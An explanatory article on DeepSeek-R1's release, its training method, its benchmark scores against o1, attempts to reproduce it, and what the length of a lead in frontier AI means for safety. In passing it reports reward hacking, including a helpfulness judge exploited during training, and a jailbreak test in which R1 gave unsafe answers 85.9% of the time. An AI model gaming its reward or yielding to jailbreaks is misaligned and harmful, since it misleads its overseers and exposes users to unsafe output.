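# DeepSeek-R1 and how long a lead in frontier AI lasts

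## What DeepSeek released, and why the length of a lead matters

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as o1, a model for mathematics, programming and other multi-step work that the American company OpenAI had fully released six weeks earlier. Anyone could download R1 and run it. DeepSeek reported a training cost far below what American companies were spending, and the company worked under US rules meant to keep the best AI chips out of China.

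Before R1, a common estimate put Chinese developers one or two years behind the makers of frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. After R1, that estimate needed defending. R1 also became the standard example in a wider dispute about how long it takes a second developer to reach a new level of AI capability after the first.

### The company and its chips

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng set up the fund in 2015 to trade shares by computer, and by 2022 it had amassed 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to a profile in Newsday (2025). In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would move beyond investing and work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Fortune (2025) put DeepSeek's creation in May, and Liang was already talking about the new company in an interview that month,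 Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), but its official founding date is 17 July 2023.

When R1 came out in January 2025, DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy, because High-Flyer owned it and paid all its bills. Liang had told Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips (translated in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026).

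Liang was referring to the US export controls. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both of two thresholds, one for calculation speed and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The second matters because large models are trained on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with links slow enough to fall below the second threshold, so it could still be sold legally. In October 2023 the department changed the rule so that slow links no longer exempted a fast chip, and the H800 was banned too.

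### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI launched o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write out a long chain of working before it answers, instead of answering at once as an ordinary chatbot does. In these pages of intermediate text, it tries an approach, checks the result, and tries another if the first fails.

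Developers build such a model on top of a base model, which they have trained only to predict text. A base model can continue a document plausibly, but it has not yet been trained to hold a conversation or work through a problem. For o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes attempts like those that earned reward more likely.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%, with a single attempt at each problem. OpenAI also published two curves showing that accuracy rose as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning and as the model used more for each answer.

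OpenAI disclosed little else about how it had done this. The announcement did not give the model's size, the problems it was trained on or how OpenAI scored its attempts. It included a handful of sample chains of reasoning, but users of the product would see only a summary the model wrote. OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the raw chain. It also wanted the option of monitoring the chain for signs that the model was manipulating a user. That would work only if the company did not train the chain to look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show customers such unpolished text.

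That last reason concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A rival that could collect o1's raw reasoning in bulk could have trained a model to imitate it. Because OpenAI hid that reasoning, a follower (a developer that reaches capabilities others have already shown to be possible) could see o1's results but had no method for reproducing them.

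The demonstration was still useful to other developers because it showed that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and roughly how well. They could put money and chips into it with less fear that it would fail, but they didn't know how to do it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on R1, still called the problem an open question for researchers. It listed approaches that others had tried: separate models that grade each step of the working, search methods of the kind used in game-playing programs, and reinforcement learning itself. It said that none had matched o1 in general reasoning.

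On 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek (2024) put its first response, R1-Lite-Preview, online. DeepSeek claimed that the model equalled o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, let users watch its full reasoning as it appeared, and promised to release the model later. Two mathematics benchmarks, reported by the developer, are a narrow basis for calling two models equal, but people who follow the field still took notice. In the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, the writer admitted that they had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think.

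OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, together with a system card describing its safety tests (OpenAI, 2024). Three weeks later, on 26 December, DeepSeek released V3 and wrote that it was pleased to see the gap between open and closed models narrowing (DeepSeek, 2024). V3 is a conversational model and does not reason at length as o1 does, but its base model, V3-Base, became the starting point for R1. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, a very large model, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

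R1 itself followed on 20 January 2025. It scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly above the December version of o1. It scored slightly below that version on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek again made these measurements itself.

The terms of the release were also unusual. R1 is an open-weight model, which means DeepSeek published its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it without DeepSeek's permission or knowledge. DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", which overstates its openness, because the company did not release the training data. But it released R1 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence that allows commercial use, and DeepSeek (2025) explicitly stated that others could train their own models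 on R1's outputs. Alongside R1, the company published six smaller models that it had made in this way, by distilling R1 into existing models from the Chinese company Alibaba and the American company Meta. DeepSeek also made R1's reasoning visible, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's, partly to protect its competitive position.

Liang had explained the thinking behind this six months earlier, in the July 2024 interview. He said that "moats created by closed source are temporary", that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up, and that a company's lasting asset was a team able to keep innovating. As the head of a company that was catching up, he had an interest in saying so. He also acknowledged that "replication requires time and cost".

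On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. The fall took $593 billion off the company's market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street up to then, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a wire report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. R1's preview had been available for more than two months by then, so the date of the fall shows when investors took notice and is a poor guide to when the capability arrived.

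### Why the length of a lead matters

Much of the interest in R1 was commercial or strategic, but people who work on AI safety had a further reason to care. They argue that even if the leading developers test a new model for dangerous abilities and hold it back until they have built safeguards that work, their caution protects other people only until a less careful developer has the same capability.

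OpenAI's system card for o1 describes an example of such caution. The company rated the model's risks on a four-step scale and committed to deploying only models that score "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place, a rule that does not bind other developers.

If a developer is *L* months ahead and delays a release by *d* months for safety, the delay protects the public for *L* or *d* months, whichever is shorter. With a nine-month lead, a three-month delay protects people for all three months and leaves the developer six months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same delay protects them for two months, and during the third the careful developer withholds a capability that a less careful one already offers. This assumes that the delay does not slow the follower. A follower that is waiting for a demonstration might well be slower if the leader showed nothing, so a delay before an announcement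 could provide more time than a delay after it.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek was a less careful developer in this sense. ChinaTalk remarked that the company's mission statement mentioned curiosity but not safety, and the notice announcing R1 covered benchmarks, licence terms and prices but not safety tests. Neither is good evidence of what DeepSeek did internally. But the argument holds even if DeepSeek was not reckless, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its safeguards away. After such a release, safety depends on the least careful person with enough hardware, and the developer cannot recall the model if a danger is discovered later.

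How much time a lead provides is therefore worth knowing, but people arguing about R1 have used "lead" to mean several different things.

One meaning of "lead" is the time lag between the leader reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching it. This is the *L* of the safety argument and the best use of the word, but it is hard to measure. OpenAI published o1's scores in September 2024 but sold only the weaker o1-preview until December. R1 came 130 days after the September announcement and 46 days after the December release, and both counts are defensible. Neither date shows when OpenAI first had a model that good inside the company, and R1's release date doesn't show when DeepSeek did.

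Another way to measure a lead is the score gap, the difference between two models' results on the same day. Score gaps are easy to find, and most news coverage reports them, but converting them into months requires an estimate of how fast scores are rising. In September 2024, o1 scored 62 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the AIME, yet about four months later a follower reported a score above o1's. Which model is ahead can also depend on the test, as it did with R1 and o1.

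A lead can also mean an advantage in computing power, through more chips, better chips, or methods that get more out of each chip. In July 2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data, or about four times as much in all for an equal result. That was one executive's estimate, made before V3 and R1. Computing power helps determine who trains the next, larger model first, how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. A rival can match a developer's best public model within months even if that developer has a wide advantage in chips, and the developer can still have the means to build the next model sooner.

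Applied to R1, these meanings give different results, so people could draw opposite conclusions from the same release. Some of their disagreement was factual. How did DeepSeek turn V3-Base into a model that scored like o1, and could others repeat it from the published paper? Was the training as cheap as reported, and what did the reported figure leave out? Did DeepSeek work out the missing recipe itself, or did it train on the outputs of American models, in which case its speed depended partly on having a leader to copy? Had the export controls failed, or had DeepSeek bought its chips before the controls could have much effect? Were the few months between o1 and R1 a normal lag for the field, or was the method so new that catching up was unusually easy?

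## How DeepSeek says it trained R1

DeepSeek has published three accounts of its own work on R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* covers the base model, and the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* covers the reinforcement learning that came after it. In September 2025, Nature published a revised version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement that describes the training questions, settings and failed experiments much more fully.

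### A base model built to save computation

V3-Base is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. An ordinary language model uses all the parameters in every layer for each token. In V3-Base, 58 of the 61 layers each contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more expert that every token uses. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Each token therefore takes roughly as much computation as it would in an ordinary 37-billion-parameter model, but V3-Base has far more room to store what it has learned. V3-Base beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests, although Llama, which is not a mixture of experts, uses 11 times as many parameters per token.

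This design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, since every expert has to be stored on some chip. It also adds data traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, and found that the chips would spend about as long exchanging data as calculating. The H800's slow links made this a serious problem. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and wrote scheduling software that runs one batch's calculations while another batch's data is in transit. It also had to stop the router from overloading a few experts while the chips holding the others sat idle. After each training step, the software slightly lowered the routing score of every overloaded expert and raised the score of every underused one.

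A different technique reduces the memory the model needs while it writes. To produce the next token, a language model uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every token before it. With V3's dimensions, an ordinary design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer (128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers). V3 stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values from the summary when needed. In theory, that is a 57-fold reduction. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for running AI models, puts the reduction lower, at up to tenfold. The smaller store lets a chip work on more or longer texts at once.

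DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory those numbers occupy. But 8-bit numbers risk larger rounding errors, because 8 bits can represent at most 256 values. If a large block of numbers shares one scale and one number is far bigger than the rest, a scale wide enough to include it makes the others almost indistinguishable. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

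These savings helped R1 as well as V3. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning consists largely of generating text, with thousands of tokens per attempt and several attempts per question, so a base model that uses less compute per token reduces the compute needed for this training.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek first used V3-Base to train an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers normally begin by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further on example answers that people have written or checked. DeepSeek skipped this step and applied reinforcement learning directly. It reasoned that human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model would need to learn.

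Training started with questions that a program can mark. According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. In a short template, DeepSeek told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but did not tell it how to reason.

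The model then writes a group of answers to the same question, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. DeepSeek reports that in a smaller version of the experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model, each step used 32 questions and generated 16 answers to each question, of up to 32,768 tokens each.

Next, a program scores the answers. For math problems, it gives 1 if the final result matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it runs the submitted code against test cases. Answers that use the markers correctly get a further reward. Nothing grades the reasoning, so muddled reasoning that ends in the right number scores as high as clear reasoning. DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a neural network trained to judge quality because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a network's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

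Finally, the algorithm updates the model. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer *i* earned reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433 (dividing by four, not three, when computing the variance). The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

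If three of the four had been right, the correct answers would have received only 0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73. A correct answer is therefore reinforced more strongly on a hard question than on an easy one. When all four answers are right or all four are wrong, each scores the same as the average, so the question gives no signal about which to prefer.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer *i* under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The algorithm maximises the average over the group of

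min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*

The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number the developer picks. Once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it even more likely brings no gain from that batch. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model, so the penalty slowed change without tying the model to its starting point.

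The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second neural network, called a value model, to predict from a partly written answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. PPO then compares the actual reward with that prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Predicting the reward is also especially hard for long reasoning, because a model may write something wrong on page two and correct it on page five. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward, which takes almost no computation once the answers have been generated and scored.

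DeepSeek compared GRPO and PPO on a mathematics benchmark, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at its common default setting but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it was cheaper and easier to run, and the test gives little reason to think PPO could not have produced a similar model.

### What reinforcement learning changed

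The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. When DeepSeek had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%. OpenAI's September 2024 version of o1 scored 74.4% with single answers and 83.3% with the most common answer.

The Nature version gives R1-Zero's single-answer score on the AIME as 77.9%, up from 71.0% in the earlier version. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so the difference is about two questions. R1-Zero's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%, while its scores on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench stayed the same. It seems more likely that the same model was tested again than that a different model was used. The AIME revision doesn't affect the main finding, but it is larger than many of the score gaps that people used to rank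 R1 against o1.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, though DeepSeek didn't reward length. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's reasoning and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The preprint presents one such passage, in which an intermediate version stops and re-examines its algebra, as an "aha moment". The word counts show that the style of the reasoning changed. Accuracy rose at the same time, but the counts don't establish that re-examination caused the improvement.

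DeepSeek attributes much of this ability to the base model. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so it could already produce plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. The GRPO formula supports this explanation, since a model that never gets a question right receives no guidance on how to do so. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to produce meaningful gains on the AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial improvement only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A follower who reads the paper therefore still needs a strong base model before the method is of much use.

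### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero did well on exams but poorly on almost everything else a user might want. It mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning, and its output was hard to read. DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek first built a set of a few thousand starting examples. It collected reasoning from R1-Zero and kept the chains that were readable and reached correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style, a language model followed their examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this set. As a result, R1 tends to reason as "I", while R1-Zero mostly used "we" or no pronoun. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should, and that it reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers, not human-like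 intelligence.

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with the same rules as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. When DeepSeek tested it separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores held steady and coding scores fell slightly.

DeepSeek next used the resulting model to generate training data. It sampled several answers to each of many questions, discarded the wrong and unreadable ones, and kept about 600,000 examples of reasoning. For some questions that fixed rules could not grade, it had V3 compare the answer with a reference solution. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, some of them reused from V3's training data. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all of these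 examples.

DeepSeek completed the model with a second round of reinforcement learning. It still checked answers to reasoning questions automatically, but for general requests it had to rely on neural networks trained to judge whether an answer was helpful and harmless. It had avoided such judges for R1-Zero, and the helpfulness judge caused the problem it had feared. In one run, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's results on programming problems got worse.

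The harmlessness training had a limited effect. DeepSeek tested R1 by putting unsafe questions inside 2,232 "jailbreak" prompts, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. R1 on its own gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 12.1% for o1. A separate filtering system cut R1's rate to 4.3%, but people who download the weights don't get that filter and would have to build their own.

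### R1's scores beside o1's

The scores below come from the *Nature* supplement. V3 here is the conversational model, which DeepSeek had made from the same base as R1. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating for competitive programmers.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
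| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | no score |

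Reinforcement learning alone produced nearly all of the improvement on the AIME, and the other training stages added about two points. R1-Zero, which skipped those stages, scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond. The other stages improved usability and programming skill. R1-Zero followed instructions far worse than V3 did, and R1 recovered almost all of that loss.

R1 matched o1 most closely in mathematics and contest programming, where answers are easy to check and DeepSeek had concentrated its training. It trailed in code editing and was far behind on factual questions. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run. "Comparable to o1" was thus a fair description of R1's reasoning in checkable subjects but too generous for the whole model.

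DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running o1 itself, because access from mainland China was difficult. The two companies may therefore have used different prompts and settings. The 0.6-point difference on the AIME is equivalent to less than a fifth of one question.

V3-Base may also have seen the test questions during training. The 2024 AIME took place in February 2024, and V3-Base's training data ran to July. DeepSeek deleted any passage that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It conceded that a paraphrased question would escape this filter. The 2025 AIME offers a better check because it took place after R1's release. R1's ability was evidently not just memory, since it scored 75% on that test (11.3 of 15 questions), slightly behind o1's 80% (12.0 questions).

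### What DeepSeek tried and gave up

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried two approaches that failed. The first used models that grade each step of the working, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one was correct, and the model in training could easily exploit the grader. The second was tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use to look ahead through possible moves. The possible continuations of a text multiply much faster than the possible moves in chess, so DeepSeek limited the search, which left the model stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also could not train a good enough evaluator to guide the search.

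DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove these methods could not work. Still, its report of what failed may have been nearly as useful to other labs trying to catch up as the training recipe, because it let them avoid the same experiments.

The preprint also reports that the finished R1 was worse than V3 at calling outside software tools, holding long conversations and producing structured data. R1 sometimes reasoned in English when the user had written in a language other than Chinese or English, and it consistently performed worse when the prompt included worked examples.

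### Smaller models distilled from R1

To make the six distilled models, DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored highest of the six, at 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

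DeepSeek then tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model could reach a similar score without distillation. It trained the same base model for more than 10,000 steps with the reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero. The resulting model scored 47.0%, 25.6 points below the distilled version. Distillation also took far less compute, since it required only fine-tuning on existing text.

Once a strong reasoning model's full working is available, a developer with a modest base model can quickly acquire much of its ability, and gets better results than by repeating the original training at that size. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning to prevent this. But none of the six distilled models equalled R1 on any of the reasoning benchmarks DeepSeek reported for them, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.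 The experiment supports the view that distillation helps a follower get close to the leader sooner, but provides little evidence about whether it could put a follower ahead.

### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the distilled models, along with code for running them and a sample of its data. Its example for running the full model uses 16 H800s, so checking the benchmark scores requires a lot of hardware but not the company's cooperation. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper that presents new models built from DeepSeek's released ones, describes the same architecture as DeepSeek's report does, with about one parameter in eighteen active for each token. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models for the Nature publication, which is rare for an AI company.

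DeepSeek published the GRPO formula, the reward rules, the order of the stages and many of the settings in enough detail for others to test the method by attempting the training themselves. They would have to write their own training code and assemble their own questions, so a failed attempt could mean either that the published description was incomplete or that their data were worse than DeepSeek's.

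DeepSeek has not released the full training data, and testing the weights cannot fully make up for that. Outsiders cannot inspect the thousands of starting examples or the 800,000 later ones to see where they came from. Readers can judge whether any of the data came from American models only from DeepSeek's denial to Nature's referees and whatever indirect evidence others can find. The supplement states the cost of compute, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the weights either.

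The weights also don't show when the work began, which is needed to measure the lag, but the papers contain some clues. DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The supplement also describes reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which raised its AIME score to 22.3%, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own conversational version. DeepSeek's wording could mean that it ran this experiment before OpenAI announced o1, or only that it picked a base model released before then. If it ran the experiment first, DeepSeek was already pursuing this approach when OpenAI showed what it could achieve. The end date is a little clearer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, describes using an internal R1 model to generate training data for V3, so DeepSeek had some version of R1 working several weeks before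 the public could download it.

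## Attempts to reproduce R1

Within days of R1's release, several groups began testing DeepSeek's published training method on much smaller models. Some repeated the reinforcement learning, while others tested how much of R1's skill a model could learn by imitating completed reasoning traces.

### First tests on small models

By 24 January 2025, four days after R1 came out, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had published the code for *TinyZero*, which applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5, Alibaba's openly distributed family of models. They trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target and a program can check the answer instantly. Their script ran on two chips. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, put the cost at under $30 for a base model of 3 billion parameters in its progress report *Open-R1*. That was enough for the model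 to start checking its own work.

The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* said the team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot. Pan had claimed much less: "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game, and it just works". A model trained on one number game has none of R1's range, and the $30 excludes whatever Alibaba spent on the base model. Still, TinyZero showed that the training loop worked outside DeepSeek. Small models had failed in DeepSeek's early trials on the AIME, but Countdown was probably easy enough for a small model to solve occasionally, which gave the training some successes to reinforce.

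Other small tests followed quickly. The Hugging Face report, written two weeks after R1's release, lists a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and a run on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. By then Hugging Face had also added GRPO to its free training library, so later experimenters did not have to write their own version.

### Matching DeepSeek at 32 billion parameters

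In DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version of the R1-Zero experiment, a model trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. Anyone can download that base model, so other groups could attempt the experiment from the same starting point, and two published their attempts in March 2025.

The first attempt initially fell well short. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that plain GRPO reached only 30%. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of the R1 paper, and noted that other groups had run into similar trouble. They raised the score to 50% with a series of repairs:

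- They stopped penalising answers that ran into the length limit, since the reasoning in an unfinished answer may be perfectly sound (36%). Later they added a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the limit (from 38% to 41%).
- They loosened the upper limit on how much more likely one update can make a token. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so unusual ideas spread slowly and the model's answers soon become nearly identical (from 36% to 38%).
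- They gave every token equal weight, where GRPO gives every answer equal weight regardless of length (from 41% to 42%, and steadier training).
- They threw out questions that the model got entirely right or entirely wrong, which teach it nothing under GRPO, and drew new ones until the batch was full (from 42% to 50%).

The team added these one after another, so the size of each gain depends partly on the order.

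Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reached 48.1% on the same base model by training on about 129,000 problems with PPO instead of GRPO. They set each token's advantage to the final reward minus the predicted reward at that point. A more common setting made training unstable. They also dropped the reward for correct formatting and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The result supports what DeepSeek's own comparison had suggested, that GRPO was convenient but not essential.

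Hu and colleagues state that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers (64 for each of 128 questions), while DeepSeek's used 512. They used about 9.8 million answers over 1,200 steps and DeepSeek used roughly 5 million over about 10,000, so by that count the replication took more work. The ByteDance team's claim to have halved the number of steps holds up better, because each of its updates also used 512 answers, though the team generated others that it discarded.

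Both results are best read as ties with DeepSeek's 47.0%, since 48.1% is a third of a question better and 50% is about one question better. Hu and colleagues' results with smaller models are more informative. With essentially the same recipe, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.9%, a 1.5-billion-parameter model 3.5%, and a half-billion-parameter model 1.0%.

Both teams published their code and data, so the next group could start from a working system. However, both had corporate backing. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, backed one team, and Hu and colleagues used computing resources from StepFun, a Chinese AI company.

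### Learning from finished reasoning

A week after R1's release, Hugging Face set out to rebuild the model's whole training process in public. Its *Open R1* (2025) describes three steps: recreate the distilled models, recreate R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and turn a base model into a full reasoning model through several stages of training. The company announced on 26 May 2025 that it had finished the first step. It has not announced on the project page that it has finished the other two.

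For that first step, Hugging Face collected 350,000 examples of R1's reasoning and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, using a recipe written for a machine with eight H100 chips. The resulting model scored 52.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size in the same test. On MATH-500 it scored lower than DeepSeek's model, 89.0% to 93.5%. Hugging Face had also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on programming solutions written by R1, and reported that this model beat R1 on problems from the 2024 informatics olympiad.

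Hugging Face also rechecked DeepSeek's scores for the six distilled models. Its MATH-500 results were all within two points of DeepSeek's. The AIME results differed more, and the largest model scored 63.0%, compared with DeepSeek's reported 70.0%, a difference of about two questions. Hugging Face thought the likely cause was the number of attempts averaged per question, which DeepSeek had not specified for each test.

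In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (January 2025) tried to find out how little imitation was enough to improve a model's reasoning. They gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on each. They removed badly formatted items and questions that ordinary Qwen models could already solve, and picked 1,000 examples across 50 subjects, favouring long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

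They gained another 6.7 points without further training by blocking the marker that ends the model's reasoning and inserting the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistakes. The final score of 56.7% was above o1-preview's 44.6% but well below the 72.6% of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 examples.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 example solutions were correct, so the model probably learned a way of working more than facts or answers. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the chosen 1,000. The seven GPU-hours exclude the computing that went into the Google model that wrote the reasoning and the Alibaba model that learned from it. s1 used no reinforcement learning, so it is not a test of DeepSeek's. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records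 that the team later replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's.

### Moonshot reaches a similar method

Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, published a reasoning model at almost the same time as DeepSeek. The Decoder reported on it in *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) on 21 January, the day after R1's release, so neither company could have worked from the other's paper. Moonshot's report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), gives a score of 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for R1 and 74.4% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had described in September.

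Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used no tree search, no model to grade individual steps and no network to predict rewards. Its own argument against the network was that a good reward predictor would mark down a wrong step even if the model then recovered, although exploring such steps is how the model learns to recover from errors. Moonshot therefore judged whole answers and compared each one's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, as GRPO does.

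The two projects also differed. Moonshot trained on images as well as text, and it rewarded shorter correct answers to stop the reasoning from growing without limit. It also fine-tuned the model on a small set of long reasoning examples before any reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, which compares the projects, notes that DeepSeek did the same for R1 but not for R1-Zero.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said after R1's release that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1, according to Hugging Face. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had therefore developed related methods, at least two of them without a published recipe to follow. Their work was not fully independent, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had both seen o1's results and could read the same research. But if DeepSeek had not published its paper, Moonshot's would still have made much of the method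 public that week.

### Reinforcement learning at R1's scale
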